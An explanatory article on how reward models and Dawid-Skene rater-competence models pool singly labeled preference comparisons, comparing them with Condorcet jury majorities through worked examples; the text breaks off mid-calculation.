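# How reward models and rater-competence models pool sparsely labeled comparisons, and when this matches a jury

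## One label per comparison, and what a jury would add

Preference comparisons are a common kind of training data for AI systems. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses, then picks the better response. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices and train a language model to produce responses like the ones people chose. Here an *item* is one comparison (a prompt and its two responses), and a *rater* is whoever judges it, usually a person but sometimes another language model.

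Comparisons matter most for work that no program can check. Tests can show that code runs, and a sum can be checked against a known answer. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot, and no rule can verify those.

Many of these datasets hold only one judgment per item, or a handful, while a court jury has a dozen people judge the same case. How much accuracy do developers lose by asking one person, and can a statistical model recover it from judgments of other items?

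### How developers collect and use comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. They collected summaries from several sources, including the current model and the people who wrote the posts, and hired raters to compare them in pairs. They then trained a *reward model*, which scores each summary, so that the summary a rater had preferred tended to score higher than the other. Finally, the language model wrote new summaries, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. In this last step, the language model's only feedback was the reward model's scores for summaries that no human had judged.

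Judging can be hard because the rater sometimes has to choose between two inaccurate summaries. In one item from this dataset, a pet owner writes that a drug called Comfortis is the only flea treatment that has worked, and asks whether it is safe. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist, and the other reports that nothing has worked.

Developers of current systems still use such judgments. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to improve its models. Others reuse existing reward models instead of collecting new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, does this for reinforcement learning, so the trained model inherits any mistakes in the reward model.

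### How many labels an item gets

*Single labeling* means collecting exactly one judgment per item. Stiennon and colleagues usually did this to get through as many comparisons as possible, but they reserved 10–20% of each rater's questions for a shared pool to measure agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, states that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons."

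Newer datasets have continued the practice of collecting one label per comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two widely used predecessors, HH and PRISM, and found that both had one annotator per prompt. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released comparisons of AI-built websites, each labeled by the user who had asked for the site. One exception is MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every item. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref for that reason.

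| Dataset | Comparisons | Labels per item | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 64,832 | usually 1 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| HH (2022) | 169,352 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref (2024) | 10,461 | 4 | Jha |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | 3–5 collected, 3 kept | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | at least 10 people on 2,582 of the prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
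| Arena Webdev Preferences (2026) | 6,858 | 1 | *Interaction-as-a-Judge* |

Researchers who have several labels per comparison sometimes discard all but one to match typical practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref but kept only one of the four annotations for each comparison, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above). Larger panels are used where judging is quick. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores AI-generated images, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main dataset.

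Long texts are expensive to label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) assigned at least three annotators to each pair of research reports and encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on it. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators $28 to $90 an hour. Based on those times and rates, one label on one pair of reports costs between about $5 and $22. On a fixed budget, each second label on a pair also leaves one fewer new pair labeled.

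Cost is only part of the reason comparisons get one label. In Arena Webdev Preferences, the rater wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted from it, while a second rater would have to guess. Some developers have also replaced human raters with models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model to score the responses, partly to reduce annotation costs. Repeating the scoring costs little, but a second score from the same model is not an independent vote.

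A few labels per item can also overstate how much the raters agreed. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most and dropped items on which even those three differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is 0.89 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they attribute in part to the filtering and strict recruitment. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3. So a small panel's filtered labels are a poor guide to how a jury would split on hard items, because the filtering removes many of them.

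### Condorcet's theorem and the small panel

The classic argument for asking more people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote, and one of the alternatives is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.

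Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is slightly weighted toward the truth. For a panel of *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

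where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k voters are right.

If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time: either all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Accuracy rises to 68.3% with five raters, about 75% with eleven, and roughly 98% with 101. Going from one label to five costs five times as much and adds about eight percentage points. The theorem's best-known result, near-certainty in the limit, is therefore of little relevance to the panels of one to five in the table above.

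Real raters probably do better than 60% on most items. Two independent raters who were each right 60% of the time would agree only 52% of the time, since they agree when both are right (0.36) or both wrong (0.16). Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. If raters and researchers are all equally likely to be right on every item, and their errors are independent, that rate corresponds to a *p* of about 83%. The majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a single researcher on about 78% of items. On the items with enough shared labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers rose from 72% for one rater to 77% for the most common label of three, which is close to the increase expected from Condorcet's arithmetic.

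Independence is the more easily violated of the two conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they look at the same evidence or work in the same overheated room. How much this correlation weakens a panel is discussed later.

### Borrowing votes from other items

A developer who wanted the full panel of 101 to judge each of 100,000 items would need 10.1 million judgments. At twelve minutes each, they would take about two million hours and cost about $57 million at the lowest hourly rate above.

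The developer may not need a jury's extra votes, though, because a model fitted to 100,000 singly labeled items may make up for them. Suppose raters tend to reject summaries that invent a fact. Any one rater will sometimes miss the invention, but the tendency shows up across thousands of items, and a reward model that has learned it can score an invented fact low even on an item whose only rater missed it. Using judgments of other items to improve the estimate for this one is called *pooling*. Rater-competence models pool differently, using a rater's whole record to estimate how far to trust that rater's vote on the item at hand.

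Stiennon and colleagues report that their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the raters who agreed least with the others did not help either. Labels too weak to settle their own comparisons apparently still improved the model. Whether pooling such labels gives the same result as a jury depends on what kind of errors they contain and on what the developer wants the model to match.

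### Agreeing with a panel and being right

A pooled estimate could aim at either the verdict of a large panel or the correct answer. Each item has a *vote share*, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers its first response. A large enough panel will nearly always side with the response that more than half of all raters prefer. A model has *jury-like accuracy* if it is correct as often as the majority of a large panel of independently drawn raters would be on the same items. How high a standard this is depends on the raters.

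Agreement figures cannot distinguish the two targets. In the calculation above, 72% agreement implied that raters are right 83% of the time, but raters who are right 17% of the time would agree just as often, since people who share a misconception also agree with each other. The raters' match with the researchers doesn't resolve this, because the researchers could share the misconception. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it, because success shows that the model has fitted those raters, but not whether their evaluations capture what the researchers care about.

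A large panel's verdict may also depend on who is on the panel. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Each group had only two people, so chance must account for some of these reversals. But if part of the gap is real, a jury of experts and a jury of crowdworkers would still disagree on some items no matter how many people a developer hired for each, and at most one jury could be right on those items.

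### What counts as an error

Calling a label an error assumes that the item has a correct answer. The flea summaries have one, since the post either does or does not report that Comfortis works. Some items have no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of people prefers a reply that draws on religious faith and another prefers a secular one, and neither group is mistaken.

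Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that the wording of a question matters. Asking British voters whether they *prefer* to remain in the European Union asks for an attitude, while asking whether membership is *better for the UK* at least seems to ask about a fact. Wording matters in labeling instructions too. The answer to "Which response contains fewer false statements?" does not depend on the rater, but the answer to "Which would you rather receive?" can differ from one rater to another.

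For matters of taste, a developer can still define the "correct" answer as the one most members of a specified population would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for social facts like this, provided they exist before the vote and do not depend on who is on the panel. A large panel drawn from that population is then right almost by definition, and the two targets become the same. A rater in the minority is wrong only about what other people prefer. But as the InstructGPT paper acknowledges, developers may want to give a minority group's preferences more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group, and the average preference is then the wrong target.

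People's labels can also depart from their own preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored responses to similar prompts, and found that typical annotators, not just a careless few, were routinely inconsistent. Some of those labels may not express any stable preference that a jury could recover.

With a correct answer in place, whether factual or stipulated, mistakes come in three kinds that pooling treats very differently.

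An *idiosyncratic error* is a mistake that is independent between raters once the item is fixed, and that leaves the average rater better than chance on it. For example, when several friends add up the same restaurant bill, one may skip the coffee and another may misread a seven, but these slips are unrelated and most of the friends get the right total. Raters also make mistakes like this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater with a settled preference who expressed it correctly four times out of five would repeat their choices at that rate. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

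An *item-specific error* is one that most raters make on a particular item and that the item's features do not predict. Features are whatever a model can read off an item and use to relate it to other items. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer caught on a security camera. Most jurors will convict, and a larger jury will convict more reliably. Jury theorems that allow for such misleading cases therefore no longer imply that a jury becomes certain to be right as it grows. Nobody could tell from murder trials in general, where camera footage is good evidence, that this one is different.

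A *shared error* is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction across a recognizable class of items. For example, when people are asked which of two glasses holds more, they tend to pick the taller one, even when the shorter one is wider and holds more. They make the same mistake with other pairs of glasses, and adding more raters mostly adds more votes for the taller glass.

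## How a Bradley-Terry reward model pools across items

Most reward models rest on a formula for the chance that one option beats another. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

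P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss,

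loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) = log(1 + e^−(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

and training minimizes the total. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by two. Each label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, and it pushes harder the more it surprises the model. The loss takes no account of who supplied the label, so a careless rater's vote counts as much as a careful one's unless the developer adds parameters for individual raters.

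### One score per chatbot, or one per response

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes two very different uses of this model, one of which is ranking chatbots. People vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same prompt, and each chatbot gets a single score for its overall performance. The ranking described in the paper had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, so the average chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons. Pooling is simple in this case because every vote on a chatbot helps estimate that one score.

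In reward modeling, the competitors are the responses. A dataset of 100,000 singly labeled items typically contains 200,000 different responses, each compared once. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical result that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 200,000 responses, that is about 2.4 million comparisons, ignoring a constant factor, but the developer has only 100,000.

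The comparisons also don't connect across items when each response appears in only one. If chatbot A usually beats B and B usually beats C, those votes are evidence about how A compares with C, even if the two never met. Without such a chain between items, fitting a separate score to each response would just copy the labels. The loss on an item keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, so the best fit puts them infinitely far apart and gives even a mistaken label a probability of 1. Separate scores also wouldn't cover new responses, which reinforcement learning needs to score.

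### Scores that depend on features

Sports analysts have a similar problem when they rate a team that has hardly played. They use what they know about the team, such as its players and its funding. Sun and colleagues trace the statistical version to a 1973 paper by Springall, who made each competitor's score a weighted sum of its features:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d.

The unknowns are now the *d* weights, however many responses there are. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, in which comparisons from every item help estimate the same weights.

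Suppose the only feature is whether a summary invents a fact. A developer has 1,000 items in which exactly one of the two summaries does so. Each item gets one label, from a rater with an 80% chance of preferring the faithful summary, so about 800 labels will be correct. The best-fitting weight for an invented fact is then about −1.39, which gives the faithful summary an 80% chance of winning. Because the model applies this weight to every item, it ranks the faithful summary higher in all 1,000, including the roughly 200 whose rater chose wrongly.

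Current reward models usually replace the weighted sum with a neural network. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and another part of the network turns the embedding into a score. Because the same function scores every response, a comparison can pair responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this using existing reward models in place of human raters. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, and the gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar.

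They also proved that as the number of comparisons grows, such a network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and its score differences approach the true differences over most of the embedding space. The theorem takes the embedding as given and assumes that the true score is a smooth function of it, that near-certain preferences are rare, that the network has a suitable size and that training gets close to the best possible fit. Lopsided pairs are the hardest to score because large differences in score change few labels. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% preference adds 2.3 points to the score difference but changes fewer than one label in a hundred.

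The theorem guarantees convergence, but it can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, and k is larger when scores are smoother and extreme preferences are rarer. With k = 4 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, ten times as many comparisons would reduce the bound by less than 1%. Real reward models presumably learn much faster because raters' choices depend on far fewer than 1,000 independent qualities.

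The theorem's assumptions about raters matter more for the comparison with a jury. Sun and colleagues assume that each rater sees the true scores plus a personal bias, and that these biases vary independently from one judgment to the next. All errors are therefore idiosyncratic, and more than half the raters always favor the better response, so a large panel judging each item directly would also be right every time.

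### How many votes an item borrows

The *effective panel size* of an item is the number of direct votes on it that would be as informative as the pooled estimate. For the linear model, standard regression theory gives this number.

Let xᵢ be the difference between the two responses' features in item i, and let pᵢ be the first response's vote share. A single vote has variance vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so if m raters judged the item directly, the fraction choosing the first response would have variance vᵢ/m.

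The fitted model estimates the same vote share from everyone's labels. In large samples, the uncertainty in its weights is M⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix

M = Σ vₖ xₖ xₖᵀ, summed over all n items.

Carrying that uncertainty through to item i gives its estimated vote share a variance of about vᵢhᵢ, where

hᵢ = vᵢ xᵢᵀ M⁻¹ xᵢ.

Statisticians call hᵢ the item's *leverage*. The pooled estimate is as precise as m direct votes when vᵢhᵢ = vᵢ/m, so the effective panel size is 1/hᵢ.

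The leverages of all items sum to the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d because M⁻¹M is the d-by-d identity matrix. The average leverage is therefore d/n, and the model estimates an item with average leverage as well as n/d direct votes would.

With 100,000 items and 1,000 weights, that is 100 votes per weight. If 60% of raters prefer the first response, the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points and falls on the majority's side about 98% of the time. Condorcet's formula gave the same accuracy for a panel of 101, but the regression needs only one label per item.

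Leverage also measures how much an item's label affects its own estimate. At a leverage of 0.01, reversing the label moves the estimated vote share by about one percentage point, so the estimate depends almost entirely on labels from people who never saw the item.

The usefulness of the borrowed votes depends on how well the items match. The calculation measures the noise from having a limited number of labels. It assumes that the labels are independent and that a weighted sum of the features can represent every vote share. If the features leave out something that matters to an item, its 100 borrowed votes are in effect votes on a somewhat different item. Adding features improves the match but leaves fewer borrowed votes per item. With 10,000 weights, the average item borrows only ten votes, and on a 60–40 item the model would side with the majority about three times in four.

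Real datasets can supply few votes per item by this count. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear scorers on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, using 10,000 comparisons at a time. Each embedding contains 4,096 numbers, so an average item would borrow about 2.4 votes, or more if the training procedure keeps the weights small.

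No such count works for a full neural network. A network with seven billion weights and 100,000 comparisons would have an n/d of 0.00001 votes, which would make pooling useless, but pooling plainly works. The weights are far from free to vary, because training starts from a pretrained model and usually moves it only a little, and many different settings of the weights give the same scores. The features also change during training, so an item's leverage depends on the labels as well as the texts. A developer could roughly estimate the effective panel size for an item by reversing one label, retraining, and measuring how far the item's estimate moves. But repeating this for many items would take a lot of computation, and it would not show whether the borrowed votes came from comparable items.

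### Items unlike the rest

Individual items can differ greatly from the average. Suppose one feature marks prompts about medieval Welsh poetry, and the two responses differ on it in only ten of the 100,000 items. Only those ten labels determine the feature's weight. If the ten items are otherwise ordinary, each has a leverage of at least about 0.1, so its effective panel has at most about ten people, whatever the average for the dataset. If the responses differ on the feature in only one item, that item has a leverage of 1 and the fit reproduces its single label.

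The same formula can even give items outside the training data a leverage above 1, which means that one direct vote would be more informative than the model's estimate. Reinforcement learning can create such items because it rewards the language model for high-scoring responses, which may not resemble anything that raters compared.

To measure the effect of a mismatch, Pukdee and colleagues trained a version of their linear scorer on comparisons from each of four datasets and tested every version on items from one of them, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

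| Training data (10,000 comparisons each) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback items |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |

All four versions had the same number of comparisons and weights, so n/d was identical. The two weakest were trained on safety datasets, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. Pukdee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to *connectivity*, which is low when test responses differ in ways that the training comparisons hardly cover. Both safety datasets had low connectivity to the test items. SHP had the highest connectivity but did worse than UltraFeedback, whose scorer put larger gaps between the responses' scores and so was less likely to get their order wrong.

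### What the scores converge to

More data removes the noise from a pooled estimate, but what is left? Take an item with vote share p, and suppose the model predicts q. Over many raters, its average loss on that item is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, the model does best by predicting 70%. Predicting 100% would be worse, even if the first response is in fact correct. The labels contain no information about the correct answer beyond what the raters' choices reveal, so the fit aims at the vote share.

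Pukdee and colleagues prove the general version. With unlimited data, the fit reproduces the vote shares exactly if differences between scores can represent them. Otherwise it converges to the approximation that is closest on average over the pairs that the dataset compares. They tested this on artificial data, using two sets of preferences with the same best approximation. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model could represent the preferences and 6.6 points when it could not. More data improved the score estimates in both cases, but part of the 6.6-point error would remain with any amount of data.

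A reward model also can't distinguish between items that have the same features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define the vote share given the features as the average vote share across all such items. Suppose two equally common kinds of item have the same features, but 90% of raters prefer the first response on one kind and 40% do on the other. The model's best prediction for both is 65%, so it always favors the first response, while a large panel would choose the second response on half of the items.

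If items with the same features have their majorities on the same side, the more likely side given the features is the large-panel majority. A well-trained reward model that can represent these vote shares is then about as accurate as a jury. It doesn't need to learn the exact vote shares, because its verdict depends only on which response scores higher. Sun and colleagues base an alternative training method on this observation.

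A reward model with useful features can still misrank responses when its scoring function is too simple. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that a linear reward model can rank two responses against the unanimous preference of its raters. In a simple example, three answers to a prompt have 100, 200 and 1,000 words, and length is the only feature. Every rater likes the longest answer best, then the shortest, then the middle one. The two comparisons with the longest answer involve large differences in length and dominate the fit, so length gets a positive weight. The model then scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word answer, though all the raters prefer the shorter one. Pooling therefore misranks a pair that any single label would have ranked correctly.

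### When raters want different things

Even if the features identify every response perfectly, a single score per response can fail to match the panel. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. A third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, while a panel judging any one pair would have a clear majority.

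Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts: loss from information its features leave out, and loss from disagreement that no single score can represent. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but increase the second, because distinguishing more responses exposes more preference cycles. In their experiments on three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A scoring function can ignore any feature, though, so with unlimited data and perfect training, adding features never raises the lowest achievable total. The higher totals with more features more likely reflect limited data or imperfect training.

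A single score can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle and the majorities form a consistent ranking. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who writes about struggling with a loss, could receive a religious reply, a secular reply or a curt reply. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the secular reply first, the curt one second and the religious one last.

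| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | What the best-fitting scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Religious or secular | 60% | 42% |
| Religious or curt | 60% | 78% |
| Secular or curt | 100% | 82% |

A large panel would choose the religious reply over either of the others, but the reward model scores the secular reply highest, even with unlimited data and when it can assign any score to each reply.

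*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why. It proves that under these ideal conditions, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average vote share against the other candidates. The religious reply gets 60% against each rival, so it averages 60%. The secular reply gets 40% against the religious reply and 100% against the other, so it averages 70%.

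At the best fit, no change to a response's score can reduce the loss, so the response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its average actual vote share. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation, which is central to the proof, back to Zermelo. The predicted average always rises with the score, so the response with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

A Borda count depends on which other responses were compared. Without the curt reply, the religious one wins 60–40. A panel asked to choose between the religious and secular replies would not have considered the curt one. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicates, which are common because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Each extra copy of a response counts as another opponent and can change the order of the rest. One remedy gives less weight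 to responses in crowded regions of the embedding space, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

Some developers may prefer the Borda result because it favors replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes, although critics object that this rewards blandness. But if we define the correct answer as the one most of the population prefers, the model is wrong about the religious and secular replies, and a jury would be right.

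A third candidate can interfere in singly labeled data even when each prompt has only two responses, as in many datasets. This is because a reward model that pools across prompts treats similar responses as the same candidate. If its features identify a reply only as religious, secular or curt, then thousands of prompts with two replies each recreate the three-way contest above. Fitting a separate score for each response would avoid this, since each prompt would then have only its own two candidates.

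Xiao and colleagues offer a more reassuring result. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, and prove that the fit then ranks the responses by their number of recorded wins, so a response that won all its comparisons gets the top score. They present this as a reason training on human preferences works well in practice. However, the "majority" in their theorem is the one person who judged each pair. If three different raters each judge one pair of the replies above, the religious reply wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and the secular reply wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. So the theorem's top response is slightly more likely to be the secular one, as the Borda count would suggest.

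In other cases the score matches the panel's vote, but neither reflects how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low, and a panel of customers would vote the same way. Yet the grant matters a great deal to the minority, and mentioning it bothers the majority only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Comparisons do rank responses correctly by average benefit in some cases, for instance when raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response.

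The raters may also have been answering different questions. In HH-RLHF, half of the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful, and a reward model trained on all of them isn't told which question each label answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

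*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead of one, so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of raters who do. For the replies above, models with 60% of the total weight would put the religious reply first and the rest would put the secular one first. This would match the raters' vote shares exactly for all three pairs, which no single score can do. But infinitely many mixes of raters can produce the same vote shares, so the models need not correspond to real groups of people.

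## How a Dawid-Skene model pools across raters

A Dawid-Skene model's only input is a record of which rater gave which answer to which item, without the text of the prompt or the responses. From this record it estimates how often each rater is right and gives the better raters' votes more weight. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, ignores who supplied each label.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the model to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyzes the original data, in which several anaesthetists rated the same 45 patients.

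### The 1979 model

Each item has a hidden correct answer. For a comparison, the answer is either "the first response is better" or "the second response is better". The model has one set of numbers for how common each answer is, and a *confusion matrix* for each rater, which gives the chance of each vote for each correct answer. One rater's matrix might look like this:

| Correct answer | Votes for the first response | Votes for the second response |
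|---|---|---|
| First is better | 95% | 5% |
| Second is better | 40% | 60% |

This rater leans toward whichever response comes first, so their vote for the second response is stronger evidence than their vote for the first. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, a vote for the first is right 70% of the time (0.95 / 1.35), and a vote for the second is right 92% of the time (0.60 / 0.65).

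The model assumes that a rater's confusion matrix is the same for every item, so no item is harder than another with the same correct answer. It also assumes, as in Condorcet's theorem, that raters err independently once the correct answer is fixed. A later section covers correlated errors.

Let π(k) be the share of items whose correct answer is k, and let θⱼ(k, v) be the chance that rater j votes v when the answer is k. The probability of the whole record is then

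P(votes) = Πᵢ Σₖ π(k) · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, vᵢⱼ),

where vᵢⱼ is rater j's vote on item i. For each item, the formula takes every possible correct answer in turn, multiplies its frequency by the chance of each vote the item received, and adds up the results. Raters don't have to judge every item, because the inner product simply leaves out anyone who didn't vote.

Under a Dawid-Skene model, a large enough panel would be right on every item if the average rater is better than chance whichever answer is correct, as under Sun and colleagues' assumptions. The model cannot represent an item that misleads most people.

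Pullin and colleagues describe the plain Dawid-Skene model as "no pooling" because it estimates each rater's matrix separately, though it still pools across items in the sense used here. Their software also includes a model with one matrix shared by all raters. A hierarchical model falls between the two and pulls each rater's estimates toward the crowd's. They cite simulations and examples in which the hierarchical model generally made better predictions than the plain one.

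### Fitting the model step by step

If the developer knew the correct answers, estimating the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the matrices, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each answer. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two calculations. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, describe the usual procedure:

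1. Start by taking the majority vote on each item as its correct answer.
2. Estimate each rater's matrix by counting. For the items whose answer is currently k, θⱼ(k, v) is the fraction on which rater j voted v. Estimate π(k) as the fraction of all items whose answer is k.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer to each item. The probability of answer k is proportional to π(k) · Πⱼ θⱼ(k, vᵢⱼ).
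4. Return to step 2, but count in fractions. An item with a 70% chance of answer k counts as 0.7 of an item with that answer. Stop when the estimates settle.

Suppose three raters judge the same very large set of items. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 70%, whichever answer is correct. The developer sees only their votes. All three agree on 51% of items, Ana is outvoted on 11%, Ben on 15% and Cara on 23%.

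The first estimate of each rater's competence is therefore their rate of agreement with the majority: 89% for Ana, 85% for Ben and 77% for Cara. This overestimates Ben and Cara because each helps form the majority they are scored against. The next step partly corrects this by weighting each answer by its probability of being right. When Ben and Cara outvote Ana, the first estimates give their answer only a 70% chance of being right, so Ana gets 30% credit for those items instead of none.

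| Rater | True competence | First estimate | After one more round | After five more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Ben | 80% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Cara | 70% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 70.4% |

Ana's estimate gets worse at first and takes about 13 rounds to come within half a point of the truth. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure".

Each round of EM makes the recorded votes more probable under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones, so the result can depend heavily on the starting point. *Spectral Methods meet EM* proposes getting the starting estimates from a separate algebraic method and then refining them with EM. The paper proves that this combination learns at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

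### Finding competence without an answer key

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give a direct calculation that helps explain how votes alone can reveal who is right. They assume that questions have two possible answers, that both answers are equally common, and that each rater's competence p is the same for both answers.

Code a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and multiply two raters' votes on the same item. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product over many items is

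p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The result no longer depends on the correct answers. It is the product of two numbers of the form 2p − 1, each of which is how much more often a rater is right than wrong. This number is the rater's *advantage*, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses.

Ana, Ben and Cara have advantages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can't see these, but can see how often each pair agrees:

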